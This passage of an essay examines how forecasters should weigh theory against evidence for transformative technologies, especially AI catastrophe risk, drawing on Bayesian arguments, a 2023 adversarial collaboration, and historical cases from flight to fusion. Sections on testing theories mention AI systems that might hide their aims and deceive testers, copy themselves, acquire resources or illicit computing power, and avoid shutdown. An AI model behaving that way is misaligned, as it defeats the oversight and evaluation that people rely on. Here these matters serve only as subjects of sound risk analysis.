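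Karnofsky said that *Probing the Improbable* used the kind of discount he was warning against. Ord replied that its method was consistent with Bayes' rule but did not assume a bell curve, because a bell curve would be wrong for such cases. Ord has the better argument about transformative technology. Under a bell curve, a result ten standard deviations above the average has a chance of about one in 10²³. That may be reasonable for human height, but most inventions have changed very little, while a few, such as agriculture and steam power, have changed almost everything. Anyone who rejects the bell curve still needs a different distribution, though, and two or three examples are too few to show how common the extreme cases are.

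### Ranges instead of single numbers

GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* holds that a shaky 50% should carry less weight in a decision than a solid 50%, even if the forecaster has already tried to adjust for the shakiness. A single number can't express that difference, so some philosophers would replace it with a range, called an imprecise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a person's opinion to a committee whose members each have a different prior that fits the evidence and update it by Bayes' rule. The person's opinion is the whole set of the members' probabilities.

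*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) gives a good example of why people find probability ranges attractive. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, such as 54%, seems arbitrary, and more computing power would not help. A range such as 10% to 80% seems more honest. The economist John Maynard Keynes held that there was no scientific basis for calculating probabilities about matters such as when a new invention would become obsolete.

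Elga nevertheless rejects ranges, because he thinks nobody can explain how to act on them. He imagines someone who cares only about money and receives two offers in quick succession, knowing about both in advance.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 |

Bet A is attractive at any probability below 60%, and Bet B at any probability above 40%. Anyone with a single probability will therefore accept at least one of them. Someone whose range is 10% to 80% has no clear reason to accept either, and may refuse both and miss the certain $5 from accepting both.

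The person could avoid this by always betting on the midpoint, 45%, but then the range would not affect their choices. They could narrow the range to fit each choice, but then merely putting on a raincoat would make them more confident of rain. Or they could refuse Bet A and plan to accept Bet B. Elga replies that when Bet B is offered, its possible payoffs are the same as if Bet A had never existed, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to follow the plan.

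Several defenders of ranges found a decision rule that forbids refusing both bets. Elga acknowledged this in a correction, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy the rule has odd consequences in other cases. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong. Even if Elga is right about bets, missing out on $5 doesn't show that the evidence supports an exact number, though it does show that a forecaster who publishes a range has left part of the decision to somebody else.

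A very wide range of probabilities can also prevent learning from evidence. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 would turn a range of 10% to 80% into one of 50% to 97%. But it would leave a range of 0% to 100% unchanged, because that range includes priors so close to either end that no evidence of limited strength can move them far. Philosophers call this belief inertia, and Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, suggests that it affects more than this extreme case. To learn anything, a person who claims total ignorance has to exclude some priors as unreasonable, and people will disagree about which ones.

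### Possibilities nobody has listed

The dispute about ranges continues. In July 2026 Vasco Grilo linked to Elga's paper, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, to answer an argument about unawareness. That argument relies on ranges to conclude that people who care about everyone impartially have no reason to prefer any action over another.

Even a forecaster who uses single numbers has to deal with unawareness. They might give 60% to one account of how a technology will develop and 40% to another, and the technology might then develop in a way neither account mentions. The obvious remedy is to reserve some probability, for example by giving 54% and 36% to the two accounts and 10% to everything else.

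Nobody can derive the 10%. To update it by Bayes' rule, the forecaster would need to know how probable the evidence is if the truth is something nobody has thought of. An unstated hypothesis makes no predictions, so that probability has no definite value.

Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, examines what a person can believe about things they cannot yet name. They can't give a probability to a particular unknown technology, but they can give one to the next discovery being new. Under one well-known rule, after T observations that include K different kinds of thing,

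P(next one is new) = (αK + θ) / (T + θ)

where θ reflects how much novelty the person expected at the start, and α reflects how strongly past novelty makes them expect more.

Suppose an analyst studies 20 failed forecasts and finds five different reasons for failure. The chance that the next failure will have a new reason is 1/21, or about 5%, with α = 0 and θ = 1, a version that the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838. The chance is 17% with α = 0.5 and θ = 1, and 30% with α = 0.5 and θ = 5.

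Schipper shows how to work out α and θ from a person's choices between bets, but this doesn't tell us what the person should believe. The rule also assumes that the order of the observations doesn't matter, which is reasonable only if each discovery comes from a similar process. This assumption may fail when a new technology changes how people make discoveries.

When a new possibility comes to light, the rule leaves the relative odds of the known ones unchanged, a property called reverse Bayesianism. If the forecaster above gives 40% to the new possibility and the reserve together, the two original accounts keep their 3:2 ratio and fall to 36% and 24%. The forecaster still has to choose the 40%. The reserve also doesn't indicate whether an unforeseen development would bring the technology sooner, delay it or make it harmless.

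### Responsible skepticism

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, applies a low prior to AI without dismissing the theories. The "superintelligence perspective" he describes is that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and that those systems will transform the world very shortly afterward. He leans toward what he calls "responsible AI scepticism", the view that AI is improving rapidly and machines could in principle do whatever human minds do, but that the changes probably won't be so fast or so large.

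His first reason is that extraordinary things rarely happen, so extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. For example, a claim with a prior probability of 2% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 49 to reach 50%. The right prior is debatable, because a skeptic who says such things rarely happen has to decide what to count, as Davidson did.

Williams concedes that he knows of no decisive argument against the superintelligence perspective, so skeptics must allow that it might be right. He thinks this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. He also concedes that the perspective's supporters are right about the direction of change, and that the best skeptical arguments count only against its claims about speed and scale.

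The second concession should raise a skeptic's probability more than it may seem to. Suppose a skeptic initially saw a 5% chance that AI would develop in this direction and a 20% chance that, if it did, the change would be as fast and large as predicted, which made the whole scenario 1% likely. If they are now 90% sure of the direction and have learned nothing about the change's speed or size, the chance is 90% × 20%, or 18%. They can still be skeptical, but not on the basis of the original 1%, because part of the extraordinary claim has already turned out to be true.

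Without dates, this position is also hard to test. If AI transforms the economy over 15 years instead of five, both sides could say they were right. A skeptic could make the position easier to test by stating which pace they consider too fast, for example by giving a probability that AI will replace the best human researchers by 2030.

### When the differences matter

The choice of rule often makes no difference to a decision. The earlier $1 billion precaution against $100 billion of damage is worth buying if the chance of arrival within ten years is above 1%. A forecaster at 47.5%, a skeptic at 18% and someone with a range of 10% to 80% would all buy it. Only the bell-curve calculation, at 0.4%, falls below the threshold. That figure is so low because of the assumed shape of the curve, which is a good reason to check the shape before relying on the answer. If the precaution cost $30 billion,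 however, the forecaster would still buy it, the skeptic would not, and the range would be too wide to settle the question.

People who use these rules also agree that a successful risky prediction would justify discounting a theory less. Karnofsky could reduce the theory's standard deviation, Ord could raise the chance that it is sound, and a committee could give less weight to members who had considered the result very unlikely.

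## Whether evidence can settle the matter before the technology arrives

People who disagree about how far to trust a theory could wait for more evidence, but a forecast of a new technology is useful only before the technology arrives. Subjective Bayesianism allows almost any starting point, and its defenders usually answer the charge of arbitrariness by saying that shared evidence eventually makes people's opinions converge. That answer works for coins and car accidents, but for a new technology it also matters how quickly opinions converge and what can keep them apart.

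### When opinions merge

The standard result, which the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962, concerns two people who have different priors, watch the same stream of data forever and update by Bayes' rule. The main condition, as QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains, is that neither gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible. Both can then be certain that their forecasts will merge, meaning the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event will shrink to zero.

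The condition requires more than agreement about which finite sequences of results are possible. Suppose one person is certain that a coin lands heads half the time, and another is certain that it lands heads 60% of the time. Both think any finite sequence of heads and tails could occur. But one is sure that the share of heads will settle at 50% and the other is sure that it will settle at 60%, so even after a million tosses they will disagree about the next one. They could avoid this by each leaving a small chance that the other is right. If the coin does land heads 60% of the time, someone who initially gave that a one in a million chance, and otherwise thought the coin was fair, would typically reach even odds after about 700 tosses.

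*Essays on Learning and Induction* describes the result as a fact about what Bayesians are certain of. Both people are certain that they will come to agree, but both could be wrong, for example if the coin behaves in a way that neither considered. Vovk (2023), in *Convergence of opinions*, proves a version that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. Either the two forecasts converge or at least one forecaster loses all credibility, meaning that someone betting at that forecaster's odds could multiply an initial stake without limit while never risking more than that stake. An empiricist should like this version because it means that two people who disagree forever cannot both have good records.

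In *Genericity of Nowhere Weak Merging*, Miller and Sanchirico conclude that updating by Bayes' rule alone places no useful limits on what people can believe about an endless series of events, so a theory of learning has to add real restrictions on their beliefs. Belief inertia, described earlier, leads to the same conclusion. The merging theorem also guarantees agreement only after unlimited data, while a forecaster of AI may have only a few years of data.

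### Why the gap can persist

A short calculation shows how much evidence agreement can take. In a 2023 study of people who disagreed about AI, the median member of one group ended up giving a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median member of the other group gave 0.12%. Call two such people the worrier and the skeptic, and suppose they agree on the likelihood ratio of everything they observe. Bayes' rule multiplies both people's odds by the same number, so

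worrier's new odds / skeptic's new odds = worrier's old odds / skeptic's old odds

The worrier starts with odds of 0.25 and the skeptic with odds of about 0.0012, so the worrier's odds are 208 times the skeptic's. That ratio stays the same after any amount of shared evidence.

| Likelihood ratio of the shared evidence | Worrier | Skeptic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 2.4% | 0.012% | 2.4 |
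| 1 (no evidence) | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 |
| 10 | 71.4% | 1.2% | 70.2 |
| 58 | 93.5% | 6.5% | 87.0 |
| 832 | 99.5% | 50% | 49.5 |
| 10,000 | 99.96% | 92.3% | 7.6 |

To bring the skeptic to 50%, the evidence has to be about 832 times more probable if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. That is about as strong as six or seven independent positive results from the medical test described earlier. The same evidence would bring the worrier to 99.5%. Evidence of danger first widens the gap between them in percentage points, then narrows it. Reassuring evidence narrows the gap from the start, because both people move toward zero.

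The calculation is compatible with the merging theorem, since two probabilities can both approach 100% while the ratio of their odds stays at 208. The philosopher Pruss (2012) made the general point in a blog discussion that the influence of priors fades only to the extent that people's beliefs approach 0 or 1, and that even a lot of evidence may leave them well short of either. The worrier and the skeptic might agree on what to do much sooner than their probabilities converge. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk exceeds 1%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8.4 is enough to persuade the skeptic to take it, although the worrier would by then be at 68%.

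People seldom agree on every likelihood ratio. AI could cause a catastrophe in many ways, so the probability a person assigns to a piece of evidence, given that a catastrophe is coming, depends on which ways they consider most likely. One person may assign the evidence a likelihood ratio of 10 and another a ratio of 1. The ratio between their odds then changes, which may bring them closer together or move them further apart.

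### Theories that predict the same present

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay, argues that evidence will not produce agreement on a question like this. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give roughly the same figure from the available evidence. The asteroid estimate qualifies because observations of orbits and small impacts bear directly on it. According to the essay, the probability of a catastrophe from AI is not canonical, even for an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power.

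The essay's example is a dispute between Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom compared building AGI to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone alive today will die anyway if nothing changes. Yudkowsky replied with a parable about an "Asteroid of Immortality", in which AGI is an incoming asteroid and a cult reasons as Bostrom does. People on either side can explain everything that has happened in AI so far, so the likelihood ratio between their views is close to 1 and each side keeps the odds it started with. According to the essay, even a thousand years of safe AI would not change this.

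The claim about a thousand years is true only of a theory that implies no chance of catastrophe during those years. If a theory implies a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of surviving a thousand years is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so a thousand safe years would be very strong evidence against it. But if a theory predicts no danger until machines far surpass humans, safe years before then are not evidence against it. The essay's argument works for this second kind of theory, the kind Yudkowsky defends.

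The starting odds are also hard to agree on. One formal way to choose a prior is to give simpler theories more probability, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses the theory. That length depends on the programming language. A theory that predicts doom may be short in a language with a built-in term for deceptive AI, but a theory that predicts safety may be shorter in a language built around institutions and incentives. A theorem limits how much the choice of language can matter, but the limit is loose. Each extra bit of program halves a theory's prior, so a difference of eight bits, enough to store one letter, multiplies the odds by 256, which is more than the gap between the worrier and the skeptic.

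New evidence can divide people who initially agreed. In the essay's example, a company releases an AI model that finds many unknown security flaws in software. One person concludes that AI is advancing faster than people can control it and becomes more worried. Another expects the episode to alarm governments into regulating AI in time and becomes less worried. If both initially put the probability of catastrophe at 20%, and one thinks the news is twice as probable if a catastrophe is coming while the other thinks it is half as probable, their estimates will move to 33% and 11%. If such news keeps arriving, the gap between their estimates may keep rising and falling for a long time.

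One reader objected that, by the essay's reasoning, astronomers on a planet that had never been struck would have to call their future unknowable even with a moon-sized meteor heading for them, although they could work out the result from physics and geology. The reader thought the same was true of AI, because arguments about doom rely on claims about algorithms, economics and politics, for which the everyday world provides a huge amount of evidence. In the reader's view, an ideal reasoner could use that evidence to overwhelm any prior, perhaps by simulating a million civilizations as they built superintelligence.

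The essay agrees about the meteor, because the astronomers would already have seen gravity and collisions at work elsewhere. With AI, people disagree about the mechanism. Even a large amount of evidence doesn't help unless it is more probable under one rival theory than another, and the essay argues that successful theories of doom and of safety can both be made to predict the present equally well. Simulations wouldn't solve the problem either, because a reasoner who doesn't know the true laws of the world has to simulate every set of laws that fits the past, and these sets imply different futures.

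I think the reader is right on one point, because comparing only the theories that fit the present can hide evidence. Suppose the theory of doom and the theory of safety each began with ten equally likely versions, and three versions of doom and nine of safety predicted AI as it now is. The surviving versions all fit the present perfectly, but the theory of doom has lost 70% of its probability and the theory of safety only 10%, so the odds have moved by a factor of 3 toward safety. If the numbers were reversed, the odds would have moved toward doom. But hardly anyone wrote down all the versions and their probabilities in advance, so each side can now say that its theory predicted this all along, and nobody can show that it didn't.

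### Two months of organized disagreement

Discussion might settle the matter faster than waiting. The economist Robert Aumann proved that rational Bayesians with identical priors cannot disagree if their current probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's probabilities, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes the assumption of identical priors as doubtful in practice. Without it, two people can each understand exactly what the other thinks and have no reason to change their minds.

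That is close to what happened in the 2023 study. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side had persuaded the other in an earlier tournament in 2022. Some critics blamed a lack of serious discussion. This time the participants had eight weeks, and the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project while the median worried participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group in which both had to summarize the other's views.

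The skeptics and the worried participants learned each other's arguments well. In a survey at the end, each group described the other's best arguments much as the other group did. But their forecasts hardly converged. The median skeptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the skeptics' arguments.

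Psychologists call this kind of joint work between opponents adversarial collaboration, and it often ends without a clear change of mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had tried it. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

The main purpose of the 2023 study was to find questions, mostly with answers due by 2030, that would change people's estimates of the risk by 2100. The participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas. They turned 33 into questions for ten-minute forecasts and chose four for about an hour's work each. For every question, participants estimated the probability that the answer would be yes and the risk if it was.

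The question most likely to bring the groups closer to agreement was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the question's effect with one typical pair.

| | Worried participant | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Current estimate of catastrophe by 2100 | 22.9% | 0.20% |
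| Probability that evaluators find these abilities | 31.5% | 15% |
| Estimate of catastrophe if they do | 30.5% | 0.22% |
| Estimate of catastrophe if they do not | 19.4% | 0.196% |

The gap between this pair is now 22.7 percentage points. It would grow to about 30 points if evaluators found the abilities and shrink to about 19 if they did not. If the two outcomes are weighted by a compromise between the pair's probabilities for them, the gap shrinks by about one point on average, or 5%. This was one of the best questions that 22 well-informed people found in two months.

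Even the 5% depends on the compromise. A consistent person expects their forecast to stay the same on average, for the reason Carlsmith gave, so if the worried participant's 31.5% is correct, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. The gap shrinks on average only if the abilities are less likely to appear than the worried participant thinks. Skeptics who start at 0.1% can hardly expect to move much either. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, adds in its summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, that if one question could settle a large disagreement, people would probably disagree less already.

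The medians for the whole groups show a different pattern. If evaluators found these abilities, the median skeptic would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 10. The median worried participant would stay at 25%, partly because some of them thought the discovery would show that safety testing worked. The groups would converge because they interpret the evidence differently, and the ratio between their odds would fall from about 330 to about 33. But the median skeptic saw only a 1% chance of the discovery.

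Most of the other questions mattered to only one group. Apart from a question about economic growth by 2070, the most informative one for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If, by 2030, at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their own estimates of the risk, the median worried participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median skeptic's wouldn't change. Skeptics cared more about whether the median superforecaster's estimate would reach 5%. Several questions prominent in public debate made no difference to the median member of either group, including whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require companies to test AI systems before release.

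The study also found news that would move people's forecasts in opposite directions. Rosenberg and colleagues asked what it would mean for the risk of catastrophe if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten participants said the risk would be higher, eight said it would be lower, and four said it would be unchanged, with disagreement inside both groups. Some thought such rapid growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, and others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close.

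### What they disagreed about

The groups largely agreed about whether advanced AI would arrive. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%. Their forecasts for the very long run were also fairly close. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people miserable. They differed much more on timing. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

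These dates reflected different views about which forecasts need special justification. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The skeptics thought the extraordinary claim was that a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years would soon die out. The worried group thought it was that humans would go on living safely beside something much more intelligent, when the arrival of humans had wiped out large mammals on most continents. Skeptics tended to list everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities, while the worried participants listed everything that must go right for it to survive. A long enough list will make either outcome look unlikely, as with the ten steps of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders.

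The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. One of its favorite questions was whether researchers would find a theoretical solution to the problem of controlling AI. If they did, the median worried participant would lower their estimate from 25% to 2%. The median skeptic also gave this a 5% chance but would not change their estimate if it happened. Skeptics wanted evidence of an AI system doing something dangerous.

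These results are imprecise because they come from only 22 people, and people may not know how they would react to future news. The worried group considered a case in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. After ten minutes' thought, the group's median estimate of catastrophe in that case was 37%, well above its starting estimate. When participants spent about an hour on the question, the median was 17%, below the starting estimate, which would mean that the deaths made them less worried. Some of the worried participants also lowered their estimates because of new policies during the study, after saying that such policies would hardly change their estimates.

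### Testing a theory on nearer cases

People who disagree about what the evidence on advanced AI means could first test their theories on something more familiar. The economist Robin Hanson asked for such tests in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve its own design might go from unimpressive to overwhelmingly powerful very quickly. Hanson expected many firms to share in the progress, and thought Yudkowsky was relying on concepts invented for this argument.

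In the post *Test Near, Apply Far*, Hanson wrote that new theories are far too easy to produce, so people should test them on subjects they already know a lot about, and apply them to distant subjects only if they prove useful nearby. For example, someone who proposes a new kind of matter to explain the huge voids in the distant universe should first look for that matter closer to home, or try to make some.

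Yudkowsky answered that he did this when he could. He had made claims about the effects of larger brains, which people could check by comparing animals, and about how little knowledge AI programs shared with each other, which they could check by looking at existing programs. But he did not think the method was enough, because past evidence usually fits several theories that disagree about the future.

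A theory can pass several tests and still be wrong. If someone marks points around a circle and joins every pair with a straight line, the lines divide the circle into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points. The number seems to double with each added point, but six points give at most 31 regions instead of 32, and ten give 256 instead of 512. Similarly, the heart drugs in the CAST trial passed a related test by suppressing extra heartbeats, but they increased deaths.

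Yudkowsky was therefore right that a theory's success in familiar cases cannot prove that it holds for something very different. But this doesn't support a theory that fails in familiar cases or hasn't been tested in them. It also counts against confidence in his own conclusion. If several theories fit everything people have seen, a forecaster should divide the probability among them, and Yudkowsky would need a further reason to give most of it to one.

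### Whether stories of doom can be wrong

Barnett and colleagues made a harsher complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They criticized *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for relying on parables and analogies where it should have given evidence. They argued that such stories are compatible with whatever AI systems do before the catastrophe, so nothing people observe in time could count against them.

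Under Bayes' rule, a person who would become more worried if an AI system misbehaved in a test must become at least slightly less worried if it behaves well, but the two changes can be very unequal. Suppose misbehavior has a 10% chance of showing up in a certain test if the theory of doom is true and a 2% chance if it is false. Misbehavior then has a likelihood ratio of 5 and would raise someone's probability for the theory from 20% to 56%. Good behavior has a ratio of 0.90/0.98, or 0.92, and would lower it only to 18.7%. A critic who sees this person react strongly to bad results and barely react to good ones may suspect cheating, although the arithmetic is correct. Ten good results in a row should still lower the probability to about 10%, provided the tests are independent.

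Test results would not be independent if AI systems could hide their aims, as Yudkowsky fears, and good behavior would then have a likelihood ratio of 1 no matter how often it occurred. Barnett and colleagues have a strong point here. Someone who holds this view can still make it testable by predicting how less capable systems should behave, or at what level of ability they should begin to deceive their testers. Without some such prediction, the view may be true, but tests can't give anyone more confidence in it.

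One reply is that a theory can predict how something will end without predicting the steps. In Yudkowsky's long-standing chess example, a spectator who can't guess a grandmaster's next move can still be confident that the grandmaster will beat a novice. This is a fair point about logic, but the spectator's confidence comes from thousands of earlier games between strong and weak players. Nobody has watched a superintelligent machine compete with humanity, so a forecaster has to argue that the contest would resemble chess.

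Barnett and colleagues proposed a test based on the prediction that alien drives should lead to alien-looking misbehavior. A participant in the 2023 study had already given a reason to doubt it. A system trained on human data might imitate human behavior without the mental processes that produce it in people, and then act unexpectedly in an unfamiliar situation. This argument came two years earlier, so it was not invented to explain away the evidence. But it does mean that human-looking misbehavior is weak evidence for or against the theory.

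The study also gives a rough measure of how far missing evidence would move the worried group. If evaluators had found no ability to replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown by the end of 2030, the median worried participant would have lowered their probability from 25% to 22.8%. That implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.89 for more than seven years without the warning sign that both groups considered important. The group's view was falsifiable in principle, but its members would have needed many more such results, or a theoretical breakthrough, to abandon it. The skeptics were no easier to move, since most of what could have happened by 2030 would have left the median skeptic between 0.05% and 1%.

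### What a fair test requires

The 2026 essay recommends that rival camps agree in advance on an observable event that must come before a catastrophe. Its examples are an AI system that acquires $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own and, for a pandemic, a new virus that keeps spreading from person to person. The camps also have to agree on whether seeing the event should raise or lower their estimates of the risk. Otherwise they will repeat the argument about 15% growth.

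An informative test requires both agreement on the direction and clearly different probabilities for the result under the two theories. If one theory gives a result an 80% chance and its rival gives it 20%, either outcome has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of one of them. If the theory of doom were true, it would take an average of about eight independent tests of this quality to reach the combined ratio of 832 that brings the skeptic to even odds. With probabilities of 55% and 45%, it would take more than 300.

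The prediction should also follow from the part of the theory that people disagree about. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* explains how this problem arises in consciousness research, where one theory may make a definite prediction about an experiment while its rivals need extra assumptions to make any prediction. If a rival's prediction fails, its supporters can then blame those assumptions. But looking for an experiment on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to a test of a side issue that none of them really depends on. For instance, a bet about how fast AI improves at programming might be easy to settle but have no bearing on whether people could control AI.

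Someone also has to judge how each question turned out. Rosenberg and colleagues found that questions settled by the opinions of one side's experts did little to persuade the other side. Even a question with a factual answer can be disputed. If participants are asked to imagine that an AI system has resisted being shut down, a worried participant may picture a machine defying a government, while a skeptic pictures a trivial incident that technically counts. The two could seem to disagree about what the evidence means when they are thinking of different events. A written description of the test, with examples of what would and would not count, would remove some of this confusion.

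With AI, the system being tested may also affect the result. To test whether it would deceive people, researchers need either a test it can't pass by deceiving them or a system too weak to try. The answer also has to come in time, but researchers can't fully test how a machine that can replace them behaves until one exists, and by then the forecast of its arrival would already have come true.

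## What earlier technologies show

A forecaster in 1900 who wondered whether people would ever fly had to choose between theory and direct evidence, much as AI forecasters do now. We know how flight and several later technologies turned out, so we can check how well each approach would have done. The main difficulty is choosing the cases fairly.

### Powered flight

The astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in detail against flying machines in an essay that Today in Science History dates to October 22, 1903. He later reprinted it in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). Doubling every dimension of a machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area. A toy that can lift r times its own weight would therefore be too heavy to fly if it were scaled up to more than r times its length. Newcomb thought a machine the size of a watch might carry a button, but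 doubted that a machine of any size would carry a person.

The scaling law is correct if both machines fly at the same speed. But lift also grows with the square of speed, so a larger machine can stay up by flying faster. Newcomb knew this, and estimated that a flat wing ten feet square could carry a man at a few hundred feet per second. He objected that nobody could land safely at that speed, and that any engine failure would be fatal.

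Newcomb also argued from past cases, writing that people had almost never solved a problem that defeated their predecessors without discovering something their predecessors had no idea of. Two years earlier, in *Is the Airship Coming?*, he had already argued that flight depended on new scientific discoveries. Anyone who wanted direct evidence would have agreed with him, since no powered machine had carried a person in controlled flight. Samuel Langley's machine had fallen into the Potomac River two weeks before the later essay appeared.

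But there was plenty of direct evidence about the parts of the problem. Otto Lilienthal made about 2,000 glides in the 1890s and landed safely from nearly all of them, although he died after a crash in 1896. The Wright brothers then tested the remaining parts. Their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they expected from published tables, so they built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of many small model wings. They used the results to design a better glider, flew it hundreds of times in 1902, and only then added an engine.

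The Wrights flew on December 17, 1903, eight weeks after Newcomb's essay. Their machine had about five times the wing area in his example and needed an airspeed of only about 45 feet per second. Flight was therefore a success for theory, but only after the Wrights had corrected the theory by experiment and tested it one part at a time. The uncorrected tables had misled them, and Newcomb's theoretical argument failed because he assumed a small, flat, very fast wing.

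### The nuclear chain reaction

By 1933 physicists could split atoms by firing particles at them. Each split could release energy, but so few particles hit their targets that the experiments used far more energy than they produced. Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said anyone who expected power from this was talking "moonshine". He was right about every reaction observed until then, and a demand for direct evidence would have led to the same conclusion.

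The physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and thought of a way around the problem. A nucleus repels most particles fired at it because they carry an electric charge, but it doesn't repel neutrons. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could start two more, and after 80 rounds there would be about 10²⁴ neutrons. This showed that a chain reaction was possible if such an element existed, but not whether one did. Szilard spent years investigating the wrong elements. In December 1938 he asked the British Admiralty to withdraw his secret patent. That same month, chemists in Berlin found the first evidence that uranium nuclei split.

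Early in 1939 Enrico Fermi called it a remote possibility that splitting uranium would release enough neutrons for a chain reaction. When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by that, Fermi said about 10%. Leo Szilard recalled that Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if people might die of it. By March, teams in New York and Paris had detected the extra neutrons. Fermi ran the first controlled chain reaction in Chicago on December 2, 1942.

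Fermi's 10% may have been a reasonable estimate, though people often cite it as a blunder, because things with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. It was also high enough to justify an experiment. Suppose the extra neutrons were certain to appear if a chain reaction was possible, and had a 30% chance of appearing if it was not. Detecting them would then have a likelihood ratio of 3.3 and raise the probability from 10% to 27%. Physicists knew from theory which measurement mattered and made it within weeks. Someone who accepted only a working reactor as evidence would have had to wait until the end of 1942.

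### Calculations before nuclear tests

In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion might start a reaction in the nitrogen of the air that would spread around the world. There was no direct evidence, because nobody had produced such temperatures on Earth, and the only direct test was to set off an explosion and risk igniting the air. Hans Bethe and others calculated that the heated air would lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it, so any burning would die out. Teller and two colleagues set out the argument in a 1946 report, making assumptions that favored ignition wherever they were unsure. They still judged an explosion safe, but recommended more work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

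The first nuclear test, in July 1945, did not ignite the atmosphere, but this only weakly supports the calculation that it wouldn't. If the true risk had been 1%, the world would have had a 99% chance of surviving, so the result barely distinguishes a risk of 1% from one in a million. And if the atmosphere had ignited, nobody would have survived to report it. The hundreds of later explosions in the atmosphere are much better evidence.

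The 1954 Castle Bravo test is the standard example of a calculation that failed. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. Demanding direct evidence could not have produced the right figure, since nobody had tested that design before, but it could have led to a wider safety margin around the estimate.

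One reason to trust the atmospheric calculation more is that it was a bound, so a moderate error would have reduced the safety margin without changing the conclusion. The yield prediction was a best estimate with no margin, so any missing reaction would make it wrong. A large enough missing reaction can also make a bound fail, so the chance of a mistaken argument matters even for a careful safety calculation.

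### Promises that ran late

Physicists have known since before the Second World War that the Sun gets its energy by fusing light nuclei. At a conference in Geneva in 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to release this energy in a controlled way within two decades. A forecaster who required direct evidence would have given no date. The theory of fusion was correct, but the hot gas escaped from the magnetic fields meant to confine it, in ways that researchers had not foreseen. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California delivered 2.05 megajoules of laser light to a target and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy out, although the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. By 2025 no fusion plant was supplying electricity to a grid.

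Fusion power was delayed partly by a lack of money. In 1976 American planners published several possible schedules, in which a demonstration reactor might arrive as early as 1990 with generous funding and would never arrive with the least. Actual funding soon fell below even the lowest level. It is hard to tell how wrong the planners were about the physics, because the funding their earlier dates assumed never came.

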